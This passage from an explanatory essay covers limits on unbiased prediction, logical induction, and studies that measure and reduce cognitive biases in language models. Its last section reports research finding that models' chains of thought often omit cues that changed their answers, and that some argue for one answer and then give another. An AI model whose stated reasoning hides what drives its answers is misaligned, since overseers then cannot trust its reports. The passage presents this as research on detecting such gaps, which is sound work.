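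V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, proved a limit to what randomising can achieve. If the numbers that a forecaster may announce always stay some fixed distance apart, the opponent can make the calibration error keep returning to about a quarter of that distance or more. For forecasts in whole percentages, this is a quarter of a percentage point, which few users would notice. More seriously, Belot points out that randomising makes no difference if the opponent sees the number before she acts.

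Randomising does not help with Putnam's problem either. Legg (2018) explains in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a program can estimate how likely a randomising predictor is to choose each symbol and continue the sequence with the less likely one. The predictor does no better than random guessing on that sequence.

### A reasoner that nobody can exploit without limit

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) obtained a more encouraging result by restricting what the opponent can do. They studied uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could work out given enough time, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this uncertainty, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that fact is a mathematical truth, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies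 it. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a reasoner that gives the statement 75% must buy and sell shares in it at 75 cents. Every day the reasoner posts new prices, traders place orders, and a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved theorems. A trader exploits the reasoner if there is a limit to what he could lose but no limit to what he could gain. For example, if the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, he has risked about $50, and after that he gains 50 cents a day without limit.

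A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to plan its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable reasoner can meet this standard. Roughly, their algorithm simulates more and more traders and looks for prices at which those traders together could gain almost nothing.

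Oakes's trick here becomes a statement that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above could make a lot of money. To block this, the definition requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the price. If he buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which he does neither, and the algorithm can post that price. Random rounding of forecasts works for a similar reason, since in both cases the opponent cannot react precisely to which side of 50% the number falls on.

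The most relevant result for bias is that no efficient method can keep finding a predictable error in a logical inductor's probabilities. The result covers any endless list of statements that an efficient program can write down and that deduction will eventually settle. Any efficient rule can select statements from the list, and it may use the inductor's past and present probabilities as long as it varies continuously with them. If the proportion of true statements in the selection converges, the average difference between probability and truth value shrinks to zero. This is close to efficiency relative to every observer with limited computing time, but it holds only in the long run.

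Sometimes the proportion of true statements never converges. In an example from *Logical Induction*, the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit of π determines whether a whole block is true or false. A reasoner that gives 50% to every statement is doing as well as it can. But after a true block of 1,000, at least 90% of all the statements so far are true, so its probabilities look far too low. In such cases, *Logical Induction* can guarantee only that the average error returns towards zero again and again. The guarantee is stronger if the reasoner has time to learn whether earlier statements in the selection were true before judging the next.

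The definition also permits any finite loss. A trader can win a billion dollars from a logical inductor, as long as the trader's winnings never pass some fixed limit. Someone could replace the inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense and it would still be a logical inductor, so a user who will only ever ask 10,000 questions has no guarantee about any of the answers. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees on how quickly the inductor improves are poor, and they call the algorithm impractical.

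### When removing a bias costs too much

A real reasoner has to stop thinking at some point and answer, and some biases may result from stopping at the right time. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea under the name of resource-rational analysis. They compare a mind with the best procedure it could run on its own limited hardware, instead of with perfect reasoning. The best procedure is the one that maximises

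expected value of the result − expected cost of the computation

Anchoring can be the best procedure by this standard. Suppose an estimator starts from a number that is 64 points too low. Each step of thought halves the remaining error and costs 3p, and each point of error in the final answer costs 1p. Stopping after three steps leaves an error of 8 points and costs 8 + 9 = 17p in total, stopping after four costs 4 + 12 = 16p, and stopping after five costs 2 + 15 = 17p. The estimator should therefore stop after four steps, with an answer 4 points too low. If it had started 64 points too high, it should have stopped 4 points too high. Psychologists call this dependence on the starting number anchoring, and Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues have explained it in people in roughly this way.

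But an estimator that knew how fast it closes the gap could do better. After four halvings it has covered fifteen sixteenths of the gap, so if it has moved 60 points, it can work out that it needs to move 4 more. This correction takes almost no effort. The bias is worth keeping only if the estimator doesn't know how fast its gap closes and finding out would take too much effort. People rarely know this about themselves. Builders can find it out more easily for a machine, because they can ask it the same question thousands of times from different starting points.

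The best amount of bias also depends on prices. If a step of thought cost 0.3p instead of 3p, the best plan would take seven steps and leave an error of half a point. A bias that made sense on last year's hardware may therefore be a mistake on this year's. An analyst who can choose the costs freely can make almost any bias look optimal, so the explanation is persuasive only when someone has measured the costs independently.

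How well a procedure performs also depends on how it is scored. Dantas (2023), in *When the (Bayesian) Ideal Is Not Ideal*, simulated two agents exploring a cave that contained pits, a monster and a heap of gold. Breezes and smells signalled danger, but some of these signals were false. One agent held consistent probabilities and updated them by Bayes's theorem. The other did neither, and could withhold belief altogether. In one of the conditions tested, the second agent scored higher on a measure that rewards true beliefs, penalises false ones and favours agents that commit themselves to less. This is weak evidence against the Bayesian standard, because it comes from one condition and a measure that favours caution. But the usual arguments for that standard assume that the agent must have an opinion on every question, which the second agent did not have to.

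### The record that breaks the record player

The best-known illustration of a diagonal argument is *Contracrostipunctus*, a dialogue in Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Crab buys a record player that can supposedly reproduce any sound. His friend the Tortoise gets the design from the manufacturer, works out which sounds would shake the machine apart, and records them as "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 1". When the Crab plays the record, the machine breaks. He buys a better one, and the Tortoise makes a new record for it. A low-fidelity player would survive because it could not reproduce the dangerous sounds, but then it could not play everything.

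The Crab then designs Record Player Omega, which scans each record with a camera, calculates what its sounds would do and, if necessary, rebuilds itself in a safe form before playing it. When his companion Achilles assumes that this must have ended the game, the Tortoise asks whether he knows Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The Tortoise is presumably hinting that there is also a record that can destroy Omega. The scanner and rebuilding unit are part of Omega's design, so the Tortoise could study the whole machine and make a record that targets it.

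No theorem in this section implies that for every mind there is an idea that would break it, because none implies that the failing case does any damage. A predictor on its worst sequence keeps running, with a loss of at least one bit per step. The Tortoise story resembles Putnam's proof in some ways, since the Tortoise works from the design of one particular machine and needs a new record for an improved one.

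Gödel's theorem sets a still milder limit. It concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving further statements. *Strange Loops*, an essay on self-reference in mathematics and AI, sketches the proof. Numbers can encode statements and derivations, so a system that can express arithmetic can also express claims about what it can prove. Some statement G therefore amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it would prove a falsehood. So a system that proves only truths cannot prove G, which means that G is true. Failing to derive G is not an error, let alone a systematic one, and a reasoner that doesn't insist on proof can still give G a high probability.

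*Strange Loops* also discusses a theorem of Martin Löb, which has more bearing on whether a reasoner can trust itself. Löb showed that a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only if it can also prove P. A system that proves no falsehoods therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable. A reasoner that relied on such a system alone could not prove itself free of error, even if it was.

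The Crab could have protected his machines by not requiring them to play every record. Suppose Omega played only records that it could show within a minute to be safe. It would reject some harmless records, but as long as its scanner and calculations were sound, the Tortoise could not break it. This may be harder for a mind than for a record player. A camera can examine the grooves without producing the sound, but a mind may have to understand an idea before it can judge whether the idea is dangerous.

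### What the proofs leave open

The proofs show only that the failing cases exist. A builder also needs to know how simple those cases are, whether anyone can find them, how often they occur and how much harm they do.

Legg proved that every predictor that names the next symbol outright, even with unlimited time and data, fails on some sequence whose shortest program is at most a fixed amount longer than the predictor's own. For something like Laplace's rule, that sequence's program is a few lines of code. For a language model with a trillion internal numbers, the program constructed in the proof would have to contain the whole model. This is only an upper limit, so a large model may also fail on a very simple sequence. Legg also proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself take roughly n bits or more to describe. A builder can therefore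 cover more patterns by making the predictor more complex, but no small predictor can cover them all.

Someone with a copy of the predictor can easily find a sequence it predicts badly, by running it and writing down the outcome it rates less likely at each step. This method requires a copy, or at least the predictor's answers at every step, and it produces only one kind of failure. None of these theorems shows how to find, for example, a false argument that a particular reasoner will accept. How well an adversary could search for one is a practical question.

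If nobody is choosing a sequence to defeat a predictor, one that defeats it will occur only by accident. Such accidents are common for a simple predictor. Laplace's rule, for example, would soon meet the alternating sequence that defeats it, because day and night alternate, and so do turns in a chess game. Nobody can say how common such accidents are for a predictor that has already learned all the patterns people know about.

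The harm depends on what is at stake. A predictor that stays close to 50% loses only about one bit per step on its bad sequence, the same as anyone loses when predicting a fair coin. This does no damage if nobody acts on the forecasts. But if the predictor's owner sells tickets that pay £1 on either outcome, priced at the stated probabilities, a customer who knew the sequence could buy the winning ticket each time for at most 50p. The customer would gain at least 50p per step for as long as the owner kept selling. Putnam's proof does not rule out the owner stopping after a long run of losses.

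## Testing for known biases and removing them

None of these limits prevents a builder from removing a particular bias that someone has already described. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the norm that the reasoner should meet.
2. Write pairs of questions that differ only in the feature that might cause the bias. The treatment version contains this feature and the control version does not.
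3. Ask both versions repeatedly and measure how far the answers shift.
4. Intervene, for example by changing the system's instructions or training it further.
5. Test again, both for the bias and for everything else the system should do well.

The pairs can test for bias even when nobody knows the correct answer. For example, there may be no correct share of a budget to spend on new equipment, but the answer should not depend on a number that someone happened to mention.

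### An anchoring test with numbers

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives an example of a test with a control version and a treatment version. The control version asks a manager how much funding to allocate to some purpose. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%, then asks the same question. The method comes from a collection of 30,000 tests for 30 biases that Simon Malberg and colleagues published in 2024.

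Suppose a model must choose 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and a builder asks each version ten times:

| Version | Ten answers (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 40, 40, 50, 40, 30, 40, 40, 50, 40, 30 | 40 |
| Treatment | 50, 60, 60, 50, 60, 70, 50, 60, 50, 50 | 56 |

The bias score is the shift as a fraction of the whole scale:

score = direction × (treatment average − control average) / range of the scale

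The direction is +1 if the bias would raise people's answers and −1 if it would lower them. Here the score is (56 − 40) / 100 = +0.16. A score of 0 would mean that the anchor had no effect on the answers, and a negative score would mean that the answers moved away from it.

The 16-point shift is much too large to be an accident, though some of it could be noise. Answers within each version scatter by about 7 points, so each average of ten answers is uncertain by about 2 points, and the difference between the two averages by about 3.

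However, the builder has shown only that the model anchors on this one question. Asking it 1,000 times would measure that effect more precisely, but wouldn't show whether the model also anchors on salaries or delivery dates. To test those, the builder needs many different pairs, and should count each pair, not each answer, as one observation. It also helps to try a low anchor, such as 14%. If the answers fall below 40%, the anchor's value is affecting them, but if they rise, the extra question must be having some other effect.

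After an intervention, the builder has to repeat both the treatment and control versions. Suppose the averages were originally 56% for treatment and 40% for control, and a new instruction lowers them to 44% and 30%. The shift has only fallen from 16 points to 14, so the instruction has lowered the model's answers overall but left its anchoring almost unchanged. Comparing the new treatment average with the old control average would give a shift of only 4 points and greatly overstate the improvement.

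### How a test can mislead

The two versions of a prompt may differ in more than the intended feature. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *CogBias* when they looked for signs of bias inside two language models. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether the prompt invited a bias. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time, even at the first layer of the network, where the model has hardly begun to process the text. All the neutral prompts contained advice to think carefully, and the classifier had learned to detect that advice. Huang and colleagues then gave both versions similarly worded guidance, one recommending a rule of thumb and the other warning against it. The classifier's accuracy still averaged 97.8%, but it may have been detecting the remaining difference in wording.

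The feature meant to bias the model may also be real evidence. In an illustration from *CogBias*, a model values an item at $120, then raises its valuation to $350 after reading that similar items sell for $800. The test counts this as anchoring, but the price of similar items is one of the best guides to an item's value, so ignoring it would be a mistake. A number from a wheel of fortune is a better test because everyone agrees it is irrelevant.

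Sometimes the norm is in dispute. In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that the best way to test a guess in Wason's number task depends on the real rule. The task seems to show that people should test triplets that don't fit their guess, but testing triplets that fit is a poor strategy only when the real rule is broader than the guess, as it was in Wason's experiment. If someone guesses "any increasing numbers" and the real rule is "successive even numbers", trying 1-2-3, which fits the guess, gets the answer no and refutes the guess.

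Test items may also be in the training data. In a famous puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10p, but the correct answer is 5p. The puzzle appears in so many books and web pages that a language model could answer it from memory. A builder can check this by changing the total to £1.30, which makes the ball cost 15p. Changing the story as well gives a stronger check, because a model may have memorised the method for bats and balls. Malberg's tests have been public since 2024, so later models may have been trained on them too.

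### Do reasoning models have fewer biases?

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgment, which slower thought can correct, so reasoning models might show less bias than models that answer at once. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 vignettes (short decision scenarios) from Malberg's collection, five for each of six biases. Seven models from four families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen) answered them in 12,350 calls. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a related model that answered without a chain of thought or, for GPT-5.1, with the same model with reasoning switched off.

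The reasoning models were no less biased than their siblings. Ignoring direction, their scores were on average 0.031 further from zero (95% confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074). The data are consistent with no difference or a very slight advantage for reasoning, but not with a large advantage.

Bias also didn't reliably shrink when a model reasoned for longer. This finding covers only a narrow range of reasoning lengths, because the token limits that Kraishan set mostly had little effect on how long the models reasoned. At the highest limit, 8,192 tokens, Claude used about 620 on average. GPT-5.1 used about 118 at every limit above zero, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models used more than 1,000 at every limit. The highest average for any single question was about 3,400 tokens, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a model reasoned for 100,000 tokens.

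The results for individual biases are more surprising:

| Bias | Usual effect in people | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A number pulls later estimates towards it | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Framing | Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss changes the choice | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Escalation of commitment | Having invested in a project leads people to invest more | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
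| Confirmation bias | People favour evidence for what they already think | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Loss aversion | A loss matters more than an equal gain | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |
| Availability | Things that come to mind easily seem more common | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |

Only anchoring had the same direction as in humans, and it did so in all seven models. Its average score was about the same as in the worked example, a shift of 16 points on a percentage scale. Framing clearly had the opposite effect from the one seen in humans. Escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion also tended in the opposite direction in every model, but each was tested with only five vignettes, so Kraishan could not rule out that those vignettes were unusual. Availability had little or no effect.

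A reversed bias is still a bias if the feature should make no difference. If a salesman learns that a model reacts against descriptions that would attract a person, he can use the opposite description to manipulate it as easily as he could a person. An auditor who checks only for human mistakes would miss this bias.

The loss aversion result is harder to interpret. Kraishan suggests that an agent that maximised its average gain would have produced the same reversal on these questions. If so, a perfectly rational agent would answer the two versions differently, so zero is the wrong target score and a large negative score might be evidence of good judgment.

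Kraishan recounts a more optimistic study from 2023, in which Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski found that intuitive errors made by earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Both findings could be right, because later training may have continued in the same direction and reversed some biases, as Kraishan suggests. This is only a hypothesis, and anchoring evidently survived. The 2026 study did not test the strongest models available that year, so the same tests might give different results on newer ones.

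### Where the biases come from

Knowing where a bias came from would help a builder decide where to intervene. Song and colleagues propose three origins, and each suggests a different remedy: choosing the training text more carefully, changing the network's design, or changing how people rate answers.

Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes by comparing the effects of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and fine-tuning, which here meant further training on example instructions with good answers. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's, then measured 32 biases in every version. If biases come from the instructions, models with the same instructions should have similar biases. If biases come from pretraining, versions of the same pretrained model should have similar biases even when their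 instructions differ.

Pretraining mattered more than instructions. On a measure of how well the models fall into groups, where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instructions scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Neither pretraining nor instructions came close to dividing the models cleanly.

The experiment also does not separate the first two proposed origins, because OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as training text. A second comparison gave the same result with Llama 2 and Mistral, which are more alike in design, so the text is a more likely cause. The main experiment did not test the third origin, since it used example answers instead of human ratings.

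A bias that depends on pretraining may not appear until fine-tuning, so testing only the pretrained model can miss it. Belief bias, for example, is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. In one test, the pretrained T5 and OLMo models showed almost none, scoring −0.03 and +0.04. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored +0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32.

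Chance also affects how biased a model is. Itzhak and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much larger with another. A builder therefore has to test the finished model, and test again after every round of training, because results from an earlier version may not hold even if it was trained on the same data.

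Sometimes a builder can work around a bias without knowing its origin. Huang and colleagues asked three models to choose the better of two answers, then swapped the order. The order decided the choice in 30% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. A builder can ask in both orders, keep the choice if the model picks the same answer both times, and otherwise declare a tie. The model is still as biased as before, but the system's verdicts no longer favour either position. This method requires a second call for every comparison and produces many ties.

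### Instructions that help and instructions that backfire

The easiest intervention is to add an instruction to the prompt. Kraishan added a line to the anchoring vignettes telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the original effect. With so few vignettes, the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.057). One model anchored more strongly with the instruction.

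Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, found larger effects on Wason's number task. They gave language models a triplet that fitted several plausible rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". The model then had up to 45 turns. In each turn it stated its current guess, proposed a new triplet and learned whether that triplet fitted the hidden rule. Each of the eleven models played 80 games, with a model counted as two if it was tested with its reasoning both on and off.

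They then tried two techniques that psychologists had developed for people:

- **Thinking in opposites.** The model picks a property of its last triplet and reverses it. After an increasing triplet, for example, it might try a decreasing one.
- **Dual goals.** The model looks for two rules at once, one for "DAX" triplets and one for "MED" triplets. DAX triplets are those that fit the hidden rule, and MED triplets are all the others. A triplet that breaks the rule is then an example of something the model is looking for, instead of a failure.

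With these instructions, the six models with reasoning switched on found the rule in an average of 56% of games, up from 42%. Across all eleven models, the average rose from about 32% to 39%. The five models without reasoning started at about 19%, and thinking in opposites raised this to 25%, while dual goals reduced it to 13%. An instruction that improves one model can therefore harm another, perhaps because following two rules at once is too hard for a model that cannot reason through them first.

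The measure of confirmation bias was the ratio of tests that contradicted the model's guess to tests that fitted it. Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. But when Jhaveri and colleagues switched on reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its success rose from 33% to 41% while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. By this measure, the model became more biased as it got better at the task, so a builder who used the ratio alone would have rejected an improvement. This may illustrate Klayman and Ha's point that testing triplets that fit the guess is not always a mistake.

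Huang and colleagues tested more general instructions. A typical one told the model to think carefully, rely only on objective facts and evaluate all options fairly. For judgment biases, they measured accuracy as agreement with the control answer and averaged it over GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5.

The largest gain among 30 biases was for illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence over events. Accuracy rose from 16.5% to 24.2%, so about three-quarters of the answers still disagreed with the control. Some of this gain is probably luck, since the largest of 30 gains is usually partly due to chance.

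The largest loss was for hyperbolic discounting, where accuracy fell from 42.8% to 21.8%. Someone with this bias might take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30 days, although the choice is the same apart from the date. Accuracy also fell by almost 20 points for the disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen. Huang and colleagues suggest that the advice interfered with rules of thumb that were working well. Their measure cannot confirm this, because an answer that moves away from the control answer has not necessarily moved away from the truth. Even so, the instruction improved some scores and lowered others, which is a good reason to test for every bias after trying to fix one.

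Advice worked best on the simplest problem, a tendency to choose the first option in a list. The three models picked that option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. Telling them that the options were in random order raised a measure of independence from position by 40.5 points, perhaps because this instruction specified the error and how to avoid it, unlike "think carefully".

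### Changing the model

An instruction works only while it is in the prompt, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the improvement permanent. They trained the model on the tests it had proposed while thinking in opposites, so that it would propose such tests without the instruction. The model got better at finding new hidden rules and at a different task, working out which objects activate a machine. On the machine task, it still did worse than a model with the instruction in its prompt.

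The training also seemed to help with mathematics. Jhaveri and colleagues gave models competition problems, told them when an answer was wrong, and allowed five more attempts. On one set of problems, the small version of Qwen3 solved 60% after the training, compared with 33% before. The larger version improved from 73% to 80%, which could be chance. Its accuracy on easier school mathematics fell by at most 2%. This is about the best evidence that a language model can learn a debiasing technique as a habit and apply it to other work. But exploring alternatives after a wrong answer is a general skill, so the result does not show that the model stopped favouring its own beliefs when weighing evidence.

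*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) turns five techniques from research on prejudice into step-by-step procedures for a model. In one, the model identifies a stereotype, considers why it may be wrong and replaces it with a judgment based on evidence. In another, it imagines a person who contradicts the stereotype. The paper mostly concerns social bias, such as stereotypes about age, religion or nationality, and has little to do with anchoring or probability.

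Raj and colleagues compared several ways of teaching these procedures to three models. The most effective was to have a model answer first and then revise its answer by following the steps. Training the model on 500 worked examples gave only modest gains unless the model also revised its answers. Models that revised their answers had the best average rankings on five tests of social bias, ahead of eleven existing methods, and did about as well as before on reasoning tests. The five techniques worked about equally well, which suggests that much of the benefit came simply from prompting the model to look for a stereotype.

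Two of the five bias tests give a model pairs of sentences and count how often it prefers the stereotyped one. The ideal score is 50%, so a model that chose at random would appear free of bias. A builder therefore needs the reasoning tests to tell a model that has learned to judge fairly from one that now chooses at random.

A more direct approach is to alter a model's internal activity. Huang and colleagues measured the average difference between a model's activity on biased prompts and on neutral ones, then subtracted some of that difference while the model was answering. The share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. Performance on 25 other tests dropped by less than one percentage point for Llama, but correcting judgment biases in Qwen lowered it by 19 points, which would make the model useless for many purposes.

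Two results also suggest that the method may not target bias. Subtracting a random pattern reduced bias too, and the learned patterns did only 1.6% better. A pattern learned from one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. Much of the reduction may therefore come from simply disturbing the model, without correcting the cause of the bias.

### What happens when people learn about biases

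Debiasing training helps people somewhat. Both of the techniques that Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed had first helped people with Wason's task. Without such help, only 6 of Wason's 29 participants named the correct rule at the first attempt. These 6 tried 1.79 triplets that contradicted their guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others, so trying contradictory triplets was clearly a useful habit to teach. Raj and colleagues' work on prejudice builds on a 2012 experiment in which Patricia Devine and colleagues taught people five techniques for breaking the habit of stereotyping. Participants' implicit race bias, meaning their automatic associations rather than their stated opinions, fell and stayed lower.

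Participants in these studies learned a specific thing to do at the moment of judgment. Just knowing about an error seems to help less. People believe a statement more after hearing it repeatedly, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that this happens even when people know the statement is false. Tversky and Kahneman described trained statisticians who still made elementary errors when a problem was disguised.

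Learning about biases can even make a person's judgment worse. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* warned that it can give people excuses to dismiss their opponents. Suppose a man hears five good arguments for his view and five against it. If he knows nothing about biases, he may accept all ten and remain undecided. After reading a book about them, he notices that one opponent is overconfident, another relies too much on a vivid anecdote and a third looks only for confirmation. He doesn't check his own side the same way, so he now counts five arguments for his view and two against it. Each criticism may be correct, but he has become more confident for no good reason.

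A language model that has read the whole psychological literature could use its knowledge of biases to dismiss arguments it disagrees with, and do so more fluently than people can. To test for this, a builder could write pairs of arguments that use equally good evidence but reach opposite conclusions, and count how often the model calls each one biased. If it finds more bias in arguments for conclusions it already rejects, it is showing confirmation bias in how it applies its knowledge of biases.

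### How far builders have got

None of these experiments produced a language model free of the known biases. The largest measured about thirty biases, while psychologists' lists have more than fifty entries. Kraishan, Huang and Itzhak drew many of their questions from Malberg's collection, so a flaw in those questions would affect all three. None of the experiments applied remedies for a whole list of biases to one model and then checked whether the remedies interfered with each other.

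Passing every test is also the wrong goal. If each of 50 tests has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a perfectly unbiased model would fail two or three on average. A builder who kept adjusting the model until it passed all 50 would partly be fitting it to random errors in the tests. A test with too few questions can miss a serious bias. Kraishan's result for loss aversion is statistically compatible with both no bias and an enormous one.

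It is more useful to state how large a bias could still be, and on what kind of question. For availability, Kraishan's interval runs from −0.068 to +0.005, so the average shift on questions like these is probably less than 7 points on a percentage scale. Builders can already make such claims about single biases. Extending them to new settings is harder because, as Song and colleagues report, biases often return when the context changes. A model that no longer anchors on budgets in a one-page scenario may still anchor on a price that a supplier mentioned forty messages ago.

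## Searching for biases nobody has listed

A test for a known bias starts from a description of that bias, so somebody must have noticed it first. Experts can overlook a bias for decades, even in their own research on bias.

### The hot hand

Nearly all basketball players, coaches and fans believe in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely than usual to make the next one. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this belief. In their controlled experiment, 26 players from Cornell University's teams took up to 100 shots each, from a distance at which the experimenters expected them to make about half. The players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, so Gilovich and his colleagues called belief in the hot hand a "powerful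 and widely shared cognitive illusion". The belief became a standard example of human irrationality.

*Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2018) showed that the analysis by Gilovich and his colleagues was itself biased. They had assumed that a player without a hot hand would do equally well, on average, after hits and after misses. That assumption is false for the percentages they calculated, as three flips of a fair coin can show.

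Suppose someone flips the coin three times, writes down every flip that comes straight after a head, and works out what share of the written flips are heads:

| Sequence | Flips written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them give a share. The average share is

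(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12

or about 42%, although the coin is fair.

The coin is fair, and four of the eight written flips in the table are heads. The bias comes from averaging the shares, which gives every sequence the same weight however many flips it contributes. The two heads from HHH together count only as much as the single tail from HTT. Since a head causes the next flip to be written down, heads tend to occur in sequences with more written flips, where each flip counts for less.

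The bias is still large with 100 shots and streaks of three. A player who makes half of 100 shots purely at random is expected to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players shot about 4 points better after three hits, so their gap was some 12 points more than chance would produce. Miller and Sanjurjo also corrected each player's gap separately. For the 25 players who had shots after both kinds of streak, the average gap rose from 3 points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. This is a big effect, given that the best three-point shooter in the NBA in 2015–16 was 12 points better than the median one. As a check, they compared the real order of each player's hits and misses with random shuffles, which needs no correction, and got much the same result.

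The evidence that belief in the hot hand was entirely an illusion depended on a mistake, and it stood for over thirty years. When Miller and Sanjurjo asked researchers and students about the coin, nearly all of them expected a share of one half. Miller and Sanjurjo acknowledge that players and coaches may still see a hot hand where there is none, or react too strongly to a real one.

Someone who knew about the mistake could have made money from it. Miller and Sanjurjo describe a $5 lottery ticket based on four flips of a fair coin, again counting only the flips that follow a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the counted flips are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or no flip follows a head, the four flips start again. Only four of the ten sequences that settle the bet win, so the ticket is worth $4, although it looks worth $5.

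The case also shows that lists of known biases can be wrong. A builder who trained a model to reject the hot hand as a fallacy would have trained it to repeat the psychologists' error. The coin exposes that error because the right answer is known beforehand. Builders can check a reasoner's methods the same way, by giving it data they generated themselves.

### Why asking the reasoner is not enough

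The simplest way to search for an unknown bias is to ask the reasoner what biases it has, but people answer this question badly. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reports three surveys in which people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar or fellow travellers at an airport. Any one student may have been right, but the students in a seminar cannot, on average, be less biased than their classmates.

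Another study in *The Bias Blind Spot* concerned how people explain their test results. Someone might credit a good mark to ability and blame a bad one on the test. Participants recognised that a peer's explanations were self-serving and biased, but they judged their own equally self-serving explanations to be unbiased.

One cause is that people look for bias in themselves by introspection. Pronin (2007) points out in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* that bias tends to occur unconsciously, so a person who introspects may find no sign of it and conclude that there is none. People can't introspect on a colleague's mind, so they have to judge the colleague by words and actions, which are often better evidence.

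Intelligence does not seem to reduce the bias blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, compared the size of people's blind spots with measures of cognitive ability and thinking style, and found that, if anything, people with higher ability had larger blind spots. However, a comment on the LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* quotes West and colleagues as saying that most other biases are weaker in people of higher ability.

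West and colleagues found that people without a bias blind spot were no better at avoiding the classic biases. This counts against a more charitable explanation considered in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, that people who think they are less biased than others may be correct. A person's opinion of their own bias is therefore a poor guide to how biased they are. These results are about people, and a machine might judge its own biases better. But they are a reason not to assume that a more capable reasoner will be better at reporting its biases.

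### What a chain of thought leaves out

If a model's chain of thought listed every factor that affected the answer, builders could find unknown biases by reading it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested whether chains of thought mention such factors, mainly in models that accept images as well as text. The models had to say which of two marked objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. Some questions contained an irrelevant cue, such as a written hint, asterisks around one answer or a thicker box around one object. When the cue changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought gave the cue as a reason.

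Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning mentioned the cues far more often than other models, which almost never did. But the reasoning models mentioned visual cues less often than written ones, and text-only reasoning models rarely mentioned subtle cues such as the order of the answers.

Some chains of thought argued correctly for one answer and then abruptly gave the other. This switch suggests that something outside the stated reasoning affected the answer, though it doesn't show what.

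Written hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, may be unusually easy for a model to mention. In a 2025 study by Chua and Evans, reasoning models acknowledged such hints in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), who cite this study in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, wanted to know whether models also acknowledge factors that nobody planted, such as the name at the top of a job application.

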